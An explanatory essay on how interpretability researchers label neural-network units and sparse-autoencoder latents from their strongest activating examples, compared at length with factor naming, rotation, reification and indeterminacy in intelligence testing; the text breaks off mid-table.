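# What a feature's strongest activating examples tell us about what it represents

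## How units in a network are named from their strongest examples

A neural network computes with thousands or millions of internal quantities, and its builders do not decide in advance what any of them stands for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work inside, name them afterwards. They usually find the inputs on which a quantity is largest, called its strongest activating examples or top examples, and label the quantity with what those inputs have in common, such as "Arabic script", "DNA sequences" or "legal language". Other people then use the labels to search a model for worrying traits, to monitor it or to change its behaviour, so it matters whether the labels are right.

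Psychologists have used a similar method for over a century. They give many tests to many people, infer a few hidden factors from the correlations between the scores, and name each factor, such as "verbal ability", after the tests most strongly related to it. The name is a guess about what those tests have in common, just as a unit's label is a guess about what its strongest examples have in common.

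### Neurons, activations and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and a neuron is one position in such a list. The neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, adds a constant, and applies a simple function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that token, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

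A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations per token, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in this space has one weight for each neuron, and the activation along it is the sum of each neuron's activation times its weight. If a layer has only two neurons and their activations are 3 and 4, the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) has activation 5, and the direction with weights (0.8, −0.6) has activation 0. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others.

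A network need not store anything meaningful along the directions of its individual neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats neurons as coordinates that come with the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. "Unit" is a more neutral word for whatever a researcher is trying to label, and the researcher has to find out whether a given unit is a feature.

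Many neurons look hard to name from their strongest examples because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, described by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, so the directions have to share neurons. This does little harm as long as only a few features are present at a time. The extent of the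 problem across neurons is disputed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features learned by sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders

That alternative is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called latents. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on about 8 billion lists of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most has 4,096 latents. It works in two steps. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

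f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the latents:

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of n neuron activations on one token (n = 512), and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The list f holds the m latent activations f₁, f₂, …, fₘ (m = 4,096). E is the encoder, a table of learned weights with one row for each latent. D is the decoder, with one column for each latent, and column i is that latent's direction, dᵢ. The list c contains n learned numbers that serve as a baseline: the SAE subtracts them at the start and adds them back at the end. The list b contains m learned constants, one per latent, which shift the point at which each latent begins to fire. Written out, the reconstruction is a plain sum:

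x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

Loss = average over all x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ )

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, none of which can be negative. The researcher picks λ, a positive number that sets how much reconstruction error to accept in return for fewer and weaker latent activations. Each column of D must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent activation and doubling every column. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a close variant of this method to patches of images instead of text, with 768 numbers per patch and 8,192 latents.

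The loss doesn't measure what the latents mean, or even what the original model goes on to do with its activations. Training produces a numbered list of latents, which someone still has to name.

### The labelling routine

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical recent version of the routine. Its units are closely related to SAE latents and are trained to capture how a model changes when developers teach it to reason at length.

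1. Run a corpus through the model and record the activations. Theirs was 5,000 reasoning transcripts, about 37 million tokens.
2. For each unit, sort the tokens by activation and keep the highest. They kept up to ten; displays made for human readers often show about twenty.
3. Cut out the text around each of these tokens (here 50 tokens before and 20 after) and mark the token where the unit peaks.
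4. Ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a description of 10 to 15 words.

According to the prompt in the last step, "math" alone is not a useful label because every passage in the corpus is mathematical reasoning. The prompt also includes a reminder that a unit can depend only on the marked token and the text before it. OpenAI had used a similar procedure in 2023, when GPT-4 labeled the neurons of the older model GPT-2.

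Some versions give the labeller more information. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not. Bricken and colleagues chose examples much more carefully than by just taking the top ten. They gave their labeller, Claude 2, 49 examples per latent: ten from the top of the activation range, two from each of twelve lower bands, five random ones, and ten in which the strongest tokens appear in other contexts.

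A unit's strongest examples depend on the corpus searched. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 latents from an SAE on a small language model. On a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, 258 of them fired at least once, compared with 215 on a Wikipedia sample of the same size. Even a large corpus may not contain the text that activates a unit most. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a system that writes text to strongly activate a given direction. For 31% of 512 latents, the best of eight such texts produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

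There are sensible reasons for starting at the top all the same. Most units are silent most of the time. Bricken and colleagues report that their latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so a handful of random passages would almost certainly show nothing. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar picture for a design with no built-in cut-off at zero: for one latent, 99% of 128,000 sampled activations were below 0.00002. (There are exceptions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens.)

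Strong firings are also the easiest to interpret. When one of Bricken's co-authors scored passages from the whole range of activation, without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron, the stronger firings matched the proposed interpretation better than the weak ones. The routine also takes few resources, which matters a lot when a single project has 229,000 units, as Hu's does. A well-known drawback, which van der Ben and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, is that labels written from top examples alone are short and specific but do not cover everything the unit responds to.

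### Precision and sensitivity

Precision and sensitivity measure two ways a label can be wrong. Precision is the share of a unit's firings that occur on inputs fitting the label. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. A unit that fires only on a few French sentences has perfect precision for the label "French text" but very low sensitivity. A unit that fires on every token has perfect sensitivity for that label but very low precision.

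Bricken and colleagues measured the precision of a latent they labelled "Arabic script", a label that is easy to test by checking the characters. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so its precision is 81%. Precision rises with activation strength, from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Somebody who read only the top twenty passages would therefore choose the right label but overestimate the latent's precision.

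The latent's sensitivity is worse. In a set of random examples, it failed to fire on five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. A latent's top examples give no information about its sensitivity, because they can't include inputs on which it doesn't fire.

### Twenty firings out of 40,000

The top examples also show less about precision than they seem to. A unit that fires on one token in a thousand fires 40,000 times in a corpus of 40 million tokens, so twenty top examples are only 0.05% of its firings. *ContextBench* (2025) places that firing rate at the upper edge of "low" frequency for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

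Suppose somebody draws 20 of the 40,000 firings at random and all 20 fit the label. If the true precision were p, the chance of this would be p^20, which is below 5% when p is under 0.86. So 20 out of 20 supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that at least 86% of all firings fit. With larger random samples, 59 out of 59 would raise that minimum to 95%, and 299 out of 299 would raise it to 99%.

If the twenty examples are instead the strongest, the calculation no longer applies, because it requires every firing to have had the same chance of selection, and the other 39,980 had none. It follows only that at least twenty of the 40,000 firings fit the label. Any broader conclusion assumes that the weaker firings resemble the strong ones, which has not been established. This matters less for very rare units. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires about 40 times in the same corpus,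 so the top twenty are about half of its firings.

A label based on a unit's strongest examples often describes its weaker activations only in part. Hu and colleagues had a language model use each label to pick out the passages that activate the unit, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 82 to 84% of the time when those passages came from the unit's strongest activations, and 69 to 73% when they were drawn evenly from all its activations.

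### A unit with two meanings

An invented example shows how far a top sample can mislead. A unit fires 40,000 times, 90% of them for concept A and 10% for an unrelated concept B. Activations for each concept follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 2 for A and 5 for B. (About 2% of A's activations fall below zero, which would not happen in a real unit, but this hardly changes the result.) The firings divide as follows.

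| Activation | Firings from A | Firings from B | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 18,000 | 5 | under 0.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 17,181 | 629 | 4% |
| 4 to 5 | 770 | 1,365 | 64% |
| 5 to 7 | 49 | 1,909 | 97% |
| above 7 | 0 | 91 | almost 100% |

The top twenty all lie above roughly 7.6, so they are all examples of B. A careful labeller would have no reason to hesitate before writing "B", but the label would have a precision of 10%. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations.

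They also found the reverse problem, where a unit responds to a concept that never appears among its top examples. When they searched the top twenty examples of all 512 neurons for Arabic script, they found only one example, in a single neuron. Yet the neuron whose activity most resembled that of the Arabic latent did respond to Arabic, as a small part of a mixture of non-English languages.

In the invented case, "B" may simply be a bad label, since it is wrong about nine firings in ten. But counting firings may be the wrong measure, because strong firings may have more effect on the model. A latent contributes its activation times its direction to the reconstruction, so a firing at 8 moves the result four times as far as a firing at 2. If we add up activations instead of counting firings, A contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and B contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is about 22% of the total. If we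 add up squared activations, because the SAE's loss uses squared error, B's share rises to about 37%. A is still the larger part by either measure. "B" would be a good label only if strong firings affected the later layers of the network and weak firings had little effect on them.

Whether a unit's stronger activations matter more to the network is an empirical question. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case that larger activations have larger effects in their one-layer model, where a latent's influence on the output is close to proportional to its activation. They admit the argument is not conclusive for deeper models. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) leaves the size of activations out of its default method because researchers do not yet understand well what that size measures. The question came up again in 2026 about neurons in the language models Qwen and Llama.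 Reading more passages from the top of the list cannot settle it, because the strongest examples would be the same whether the network uses the weak activations or ignores them.

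## Intelligence tests: one set of correlations, several sets of factors

Psychologists have argued about how far to trust such names since they began to analyse intelligence tests. Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared schoolchildren's rank in different subjects with how finely they could tell apart two tones, two shades or two weights. The table gives his correlations for a boys' preparatory school. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that doing well at one thing has no linear relation to doing well at the other.)

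| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

All the correlations are positive, and with few exceptions they shrink as we read to the right or down. Spearman explained this pattern with one hidden quantity that all six activities share, plus something specific to each. Let λᵢ be the correlation of activity i with the shared quantity. If the activities have nothing else in common, the correlation between activities i and j is

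rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

For any four activities, r₁₂r₃₄ should then equal r₁₃r₂₄, because both products are λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Spearman's figures come close. For classics, English, pitch and music, the three possible pairings give 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.34, 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.34 and 0.78 × 0.40 = 0.31.

After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated how strongly each activity correlates with the shared quantity. Classics came first at 0.99, followed by common sense (0.98), telling tones apart (0.94) and French (0.92). Music was at 0.70 and telling weights apart at only 0.44. He provisionally named the quantity "General Intelligence", and later writers call it g. The top activities fit that name, but someone who saw only classics, tones and French might have chosen "ear for language". Spearman had also already classed the ratings of cleverness and common sense as "Intelligences", which partly influenced his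 choice.

### Thurstone's clusters

Thirty years later, L. L. Thurstone's *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) allowed any number of hidden factors instead of one. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. When Thurstone analysed nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow, two factors accounted for most of the variation. He plotted the tests by their loadings, saw two clusters, and looked at what the tests in each cluster had in common. One cluster contained all the verbal tests, including a reading test and the Stanford-Binet, so he named it "verbal ability". The other contained mazes, picture puzzles and similar tasks, and he tentatively named it "manipulation".

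Thurstone also reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. Again he found two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it just as logical to call the verbal cluster g and attribute the remainder to a special perceptual ability.

Even when researchers agree on a factor's loadings, it can be unclear what to call the factor. In a study of about 380 students, one factor had high loadings for favourable attitudes to evolution, birth control, easy divorce and communism. Favourable attitudes to the church, prohibition and Sunday observance were at the opposite end. Thurstone called the factor radicalism but admitted that it might be nearly the same as religion, because pious students would tend to give the conservative answers.

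Thurstone later proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in place of a single general one. New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone* lists space, verbal comprehension, word fluency and number facility among them.

### The factor model and rotation

The modern form of the model is one line:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of one person's scores on p tests, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and ξ is the list of that person's values on m factors, with m smaller than p. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per test and one column per factor, and ε is the part of each score that the factors do not account for. We can take the factors to have variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with each other and with ε. If the entries of ε are also uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the sum, over factors, of the products of their loadings, which is the corresponding off-diagonal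 entry of ΛΛᵀ.

Now take any rotation R of the m factors. A rotation satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the table that leaves everything unchanged, so we can insert it without altering the scores:

Λξ = Λ(RRᵀ)ξ = (ΛR)(Rᵀξ)

The right-hand side has a new table of loadings, ΛR, and new factors, Rᵀξ. The new factors are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so the model implies the same correlations. Testing a million more people would give more accurate correlations but would not help us choose between rotations.

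Suppose two verbal tests each have loadings of (0.7, 0.4) on two factors, G and D, and two numerical tests each have loadings of (0.7, −0.4). All four tests load equally on G, which looks like "general ability". The verbal tests load positively on D and the numerical tests negatively, so a natural name for D is "verbal versus numerical". If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the factors become (G + D)/√2 and (G − D)/√2. The loadings are then about (0.78, 0.21) for the verbal tests and (0.21, 0.78) for the numerical tests, and the obvious names for the factors are "verbal" and "numerical".

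| Choice of axes | Verbal tests | Numerical tests | Likely names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, 0.40) | (0.70, −0.40) | general ability; verbal versus numerical |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.78, 0.21) | (0.21, 0.78) | verbal; numerical |
| First axis through the verbal tests | (0.81, 0) | (0.41, 0.69) | general ability; special numerical ability |

In every row, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65 and two tests of different kinds at 0.33. In the first row, for example, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65 and 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33. The last row has the same form as the reading Thurstone offered for Brown's data, in which the verbal cluster is called general ability.

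The descriptions of individual people also change. Someone with G = 1 and D = 1 is above average in general and leans towards the verbal. On the axes turned by 45 degrees, the same person scores 1.41 on "verbal" and 0 on "numerical", which means strong verbally and average with numbers. Both descriptions predict a verbal score of 1.1 and a numerical score of 0.3.

Thurstone was not troubled that several sets of factors could fit the same correlations. He wrote that asking how many factors there "really" are when one is enough is like asking how many accelerations "really" move a particle, when we can split its motion along any axes we like. However, the correlations do determine the smallest number of factors that will account for them.

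### Simple structure

Thurstone still needed a rule for choosing axes, and he developed one called simple structure. Under this rule, the best rotation is the one in which each test has high loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the others. He proposed an early version in the 1934 address, where he ran the axes along the edge of the tests rather than through their middle. This was meant to remove negative loadings, because he argued that a negative ability is hard to interpret. He also expected the axes at the edge to correspond to independent genetic elements, and the central axis, which is close to Spearman's g, to be a useful fiction. In the example, the rule selects the axes turned by 45 degrees over the original ones.

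The rule is partly based on the assumption that each test draws on only some abilities. If arithmetic tests draw on no verbal ability, there is good reason to think that axes giving them a verbal loading of zero are the right ones. But if every test draws on every ability, the rule will still return the axes that make the abilities look most separate. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder is related, but it favors few active latents on each input rather than few loadings for each test. Under some conditions, favoring sparsity in this way does single out one set of axes.

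The turned axes in the example do not quite reach simple structure, since each test keeps a loading of 0.21 on the other factor. Thurstone allowed factors to correlate, which removes the problem. If one axis passes through the verbal tests and the other through the numerical tests, every test has a loading of 0.81 on its own factor and 0 on the other. But the factors then have a correlation of 0.33/0.65 = 0.51, which an analyst can explain with a general factor one level up.

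Goodman, in *Factorial Analysis of Thurstone's Seven Primary Abilities*, factored the scores of 170 engineering students on tests of the seven abilities. He found a general factor, a reasoning factor, a verbal factor and, tentatively, a memory factor. Holzinger and Harman (1938), in *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses*, had reanalyzed Thurstone's battery of 57 tests with a method designed to find a general factor and narrower "group" factors together. Their group factors closely matched Thurstone's published descriptions. So the names of the narrower factors still fit under a different method, but the place of a general factor depended on how the analyst set up the problem. Many psychologists have since adopted a hierarchy. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the general factor, g, at the top, group factors such as verbal ability, spatial ability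 and memory below it, and more specific abilities at the bottom.

### A general factor without a general cause

Rotation is a problem only when there are two or more factors, because a single factor has no other axis to rotate towards. But even a single factor need not correspond to a single cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised this by 1914, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). He proposed that the mind contains a very large number of small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them.

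A simple version shows how a general factor appears. Let there be N independent bonds, each with variance 1, and let test i add up a random fraction pᵢ of them. Its score has variance pᵢN. Two tests i and j have about pᵢpⱼN bonds in common, which is their covariance, so their correlation is

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

This is Spearman's pattern, with a loading of √pᵢ for each test. With 10,000 bonds, a test that uses 6,400 of them has a loading of 0.8, and a test that uses 4,900 has a loading of 0.7. They share about 3,136 bonds and correlate at 0.56. An analyst would find one general factor and name it after the tests with the highest loadings. But those tests have the highest loadings because they use more bonds than the others.

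*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. In his notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi tentatively suggests a way to tell them apart. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, a limit that doesn't apply if there are more bonds than tests. This method would work poorly if each test also measured a stable trait of its own, because those traits would add the missing dimensions to Spearman's model too.

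Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model, examined closely, restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and points out that Thomson disclaimed it as a description of how the mind physically works. This is a fair objection to presenting bonds as a discovery about the brain. But the model can still serve as a counterexample, which only has to show that Spearman's pattern can arise without one shared cause. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues supplied another counterexample, a model in which separate abilities help one another to develop.

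### Reification

To reify a factor is to treat a statistical summary as a thing that exists and causes what it summarises. Everyday grammar encourages this. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought trouble begins when people turn the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" (cited in Borsboom, 2009, *Latent variables*). Spearman wrote that "thingness" has no place in strict natural science, and he left the nature of the common element to later research. Fourteen pages later, he nevertheless concluded that "there really exists a something", which he provisionally called General Intelligence.

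The best-known critic is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose view of intelligence appears as "Reified Abstraction" in a comparison of theories by Skepticality (1999). In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Gould relied heavily on rotation. He argued that if Thurstone's axes fit the same correlations without a g, the correlations cannot show that g is a real thing in the head. He was right about that, but rotation does not change the correlations. In the four-test example, "general ability" disappears from the list of names when we turn the axes, yet verbal and numerical tests still correlate at 0.33, and something must cause that correlation.

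Realists, such as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), reply that the factor model can be read consistently only if the factor exists, and that the factor can cause the test scores. A quantity merely computed from the scores could not cause them. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal components, which are weighted sums that summarise many variables in a few. The test scores determine a component just as item scores determine a total, so the component cannot explain the scores. On this view, calling g a cause is a hypothesis, and reification is the mistake of accepting that hypothesis because the model fits.

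Borsboom and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to differences between people. If Ann scores higher than Ben, a difference in g may be the cause, but it does not follow that a quantity in Ann's head drives her answers from one question to the next. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a genuine cause must also operate within individuals. In his response, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

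Other psychologists would drop the hypothesis. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2023), calls factors "convenient fictions", one of several ways to organise correlations, and would rather judge tests by their usefulness. Uher, in *Psychometrics is not measurement* (2021), goes further and argues that psychometrics models data without measuring anything. Both could still accept that the scores are informative. *The Psychologist* reports that about half the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80 and that the scores predict important life outcomes, but a total of ten thousand bonds could be as stable and predictive as a single cause.

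### What a good fit leaves open

In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, Tyler VanderWeele (2024) found a way to test part of the realist hypothesis. If one factor causes all the answers on a questionnaire, and the answers have no separate connection with anything else, then each answer's relation to an outside outcome should be proportional to its loading on that factor.

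VanderWeele applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people rate for agreement. One factor fits the answers well. The data came from 12,998 Americans with an average age of 66, and the outcome was death within four years. People who scored high on "I am satisfied with my life" had 0.72 times the risk of dying, after adjustment for health, income and many other variables. For the statement about changing almost nothing if one could live one's life over, the figure was 0.98, which is almost no difference. The test rejected a single underlying cause, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. The scale may still be a reasonable summary of several different things, and VanderWeele does not conclude that it is bad.

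The number of factors can be higher or lower than the number of things being measured. If anxiety makes people depressed and depression makes them anxious, the two will become more and more correlated. VanderWeele's simulations suggest that after relatively few steps, a questionnaire given only once may show a single factor even though there are two conditions.

The opposite error, finding two factors where there is only one variable, comes from questions that cover different parts of a range. VanderWeele simulated six measures of one variable, then cut three of them off just below zero and the other three just above it. The first three then distinguished only among high values, and the last three only among low ones. A one-factor model fitted the results badly, while a two-factor model fitted well (p = 0.88), with loadings of about 0.9 for the first three measures on one factor and about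 0.8 for the last three on the other. Questionnaires on optimism often give two factors, which some researchers read as independent traits of optimism and pessimism. But a single trait would also give two factors if strongly disagreeing with a gloomy statement was a poor guide to how optimistic someone was.

SAE latents have this kind of cut-off because they cannot be negative. If a network represents a property along one direction, with some inputs far on the positive side and others far on the negative side, an SAE will usually need two latents to reconstruct it. Their top examples would come from opposite ends of the range, so researchers could easily give the two latents unrelated names.

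### Factor indeterminacy

Even if we have fixed the rotation and know every loading exactly, we cannot work out a person's factor scores. The model has p + m unknowns for each person (m factors and p unique parts), but we observe only p test scores. This problem is called factor indeterminacy. Carel Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces it to Wilson's review of Spearman's 1927 book.

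The usual remedy is to take the best linear estimate of the factor from the scores. Let ρ be the correlation between this estimate and the factor. Whenever ρ is below 1, we can add to the estimate a random quantity that is unrelated to the scores and has exactly the missing variance, and the sum will satisfy every assumption of the model. Subtracting the same quantity gives another valid version of the factor. These two versions correlate at 2ρ² − 1, the lowest correlation possible between valid versions. Even at ρ = 0.71, they are almost uncorrelated.

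In the four-test example, ρ² is 0.85 for "general ability" and 0.65 for "verbal versus numerical". Two valid versions of "general ability" can therefore correlate as weakly as 0.70, and two versions of "verbal versus numerical" as weakly as 0.29. Two psychologists could agree on every loading and both names but still mean traits that rank people very differently.

Increasing the number of tests to 40, with the same loadings and half of them verbal, raises the lowest correlation for "verbal versus numerical" from 0.29 to 0.90, and with 400 tests it reaches 0.99. Earlier writers had shown that the indeterminacy fades in this way for particular versions of the model. Peeters proves it for any factor model with a fixed rotation, provided that, as the number of observed variables grows, the number of factors stays finite, every factor keeps a fixed share of the variables, and the nonzero loadings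 do not shrink towards zero relative to the noise. The loadings can be weak as long as there are enough of them. The model may therefore be a poor fit for traditional questionnaires, which have few items, and better suited to data with hundreds or thousands of variables.

The result makes the factor scores unique once someone has chosen the axes, so it does not help us choose them. It also does not show that the factor is a single cause. If Thomson were right, a long enough series of tests would determine g precisely, even though g would be the total of all the bonds. Peeters is willing to treat a factor as real when the model adequately describes how the data arose, but warns that describing a factor in words neither explains it nor establishes that it exists.

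### Where networks differ

Peeters notes that the factor model is itself a kind of linear autoencoder, and its parts line up with those of an SAE.

| Intelligence testing | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| person | input token |
| test | neuron |
| loading of a test on a factor | weight of a neuron in a latent's direction |
| person's factor score | latent's activation on the token |

Psychologists can name a factor by reading the questions on the tests that load highly on it. Researchers can't name a latent the same way from the neurons with the largest weights in its direction, because a neuron has no wording to read. Naming the latent from its top examples is like naming verbal ability after meeting only the twenty highest scorers out of 40,000 people. If most of them happened to be lawyers, a psychologist might label the factor "legal training". In this respect a factor's name has better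 support than a latent's, because a loading reflects the scores of everyone who took the test, including those who did badly.

In other respects networks are easier to study. A latent's activation is calculated, so anyone who runs the same SAE on the same text gets the same number, and there is no factor indeterminacy. But latents are like Borsboom's principal components in this respect, and the original model does not use them. We can therefore know a latent's exact activation without knowing whether the model itself has a corresponding variable. Neurons differ because later layers do use their activations, though it remains uncertain what they use them for.

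Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing one unit's activation, keeping the input the same, and observing how the output changes. Psychologists cannot set a person's g to a chosen value and repeat the test, so they rely on indirect evidence of construct validity. The network experiment takes place within a single system, whereas Borsboom and colleagues hold that the factor model supports no conclusions about a single person. The experiment can show that the unit has an effect, but the effect may still fit more than one name. If someone could have increased Thurstone's radicalism factor in a student, and the student had then stopped going to church, the factor could still have been called either radicalism or religion.

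## Random numbers, nonsense questionnaires and untrained networks

Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about what to call real correlations. Other researchers have tried the same kind of naming on meaningless data, or on data whose hidden factors they had chosen themselves. A negative control runs the whole procedure on material known to lack what the procedure is meant to find. If this still produces convincing names, then convincing names from real material are weak evidence.

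### Supervisors who did not exist

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, presented what looked like an ordinary management study in which 50 employees had rated their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors accounted for 71% of the variance in the ratings, and the factors were easy to name. They called one "social leadership" because it had high loadings for warm (0.72), active (0.71), enthusiastic (0.64) and ambitious (0.55). They called another "reliability" because it had high loadings for trustworthy (0.80) and humble (0.55). They could also recall published studies that supported the results.

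The employees did not exist, and their ratings were random numbers from a published table. Armstrong and Soelberg attached the trait names to the columns before the analysis. They ran it only once, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

The analysis built its factors from chance correlations. Twenty traits make 190 pairs. With 50 people and purely random ratings, the correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. We should expect nine or ten pairs to pass the usual 5% significance test, and the largest correlation to be around 0.4. The 71% is also less impressive than it sounds, because nine of twenty equally large components would account for 45%, and the procedure keeps the largest ones.

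A reader who knows English will see a theme in almost any three words for a supervisor's character, because most of these words are connected in some way. Armstrong and Soelberg gave the name "fascism" to a factor with negative loadings for sensitive and democratic and a positive loading for responsible, although the name fits only the first two.

They also surveyed 46 published factor analyses from six journals. Thirty gave no evidence that the factors were reliable, and 21 of those gave no evidence of validity either. They proposed splitting the data and comparing the factors from each part, writing down the expected factors in advance, or repeating the analysis on random numbers with the same number of people and variables. Psychologists already had a version of the last method, called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the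 same rank in random data.

### Boxes with known dimensions

A year earlier, Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, tried a problem with a known answer. An imaginary researcher called Tom Swift received 63 metal boxes and took 11 measurements of each, including volume, weight and surface area. All 11 depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift's analysis gave three components that accounted for 90.7% of the variance, and he called them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness". When he added nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he got five components, which he called "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length". Armstrong concluded that factor analysis, by itself, can mislead people who use it to develop a theory.

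Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's technique instead. They list six mistakes:

- He used principal components, which mix what the measurements share with what is peculiar to each.
- He kept only components that accounted for more variance than a single measurement.
- He forced the components to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's way of generating boxes made wide boxes thicker (a correlation of 0.60).
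- He ignored every loading below 0.7.
- He measured cost only once.
- He included products such as volume in a model that allows only sums.

Preacher and MacCallum repeated the analysis on a reconstruction of the data. Parallel analysis suggested four factors. When they let the factors correlate, the four were thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost.

This is a good defence of factor analysis, although correcting the mistakes helps less than the list of them suggests. Swift had also tried four components and named them "thickness", "width", "length" and "intensity", so most of the improvement in the names came from keeping a fourth factor. The corrected analysis still merges density and cost, because a single measurement of cost cannot define its own factor. Preacher and MacCallum also preferred four factors to five partly because the fifth did not make the solution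 easier to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a reasonable tie-breaker, but Armstrong and Soelberg's random ratings had also produced factors that were easy to interpret.

### A reliable measure of nothing

People don't answer questionnaires at random, even when the questions are meaningless. Maul (2017) gave people questionnaires made of placeholder Latin, or of item numbers with no text, and the answers passed the usual quality checks. Arias et al. (2020) investigated why in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*.

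In the first study by Arias et al., 610 people rated eight statements about whether a person can change how "gavagai" they are. The statements came from Maul, who had replaced the key word in a questionnaire about intelligence. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. Alpha measures internal consistency and approaches 1 as the answers to different items correlate more strongly. The answers also correlated at 0.54 with answers to the original questionnaire. Arias et al. then asked people whether they had given the word a meaning.

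| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence version |
|---|---|---|---|
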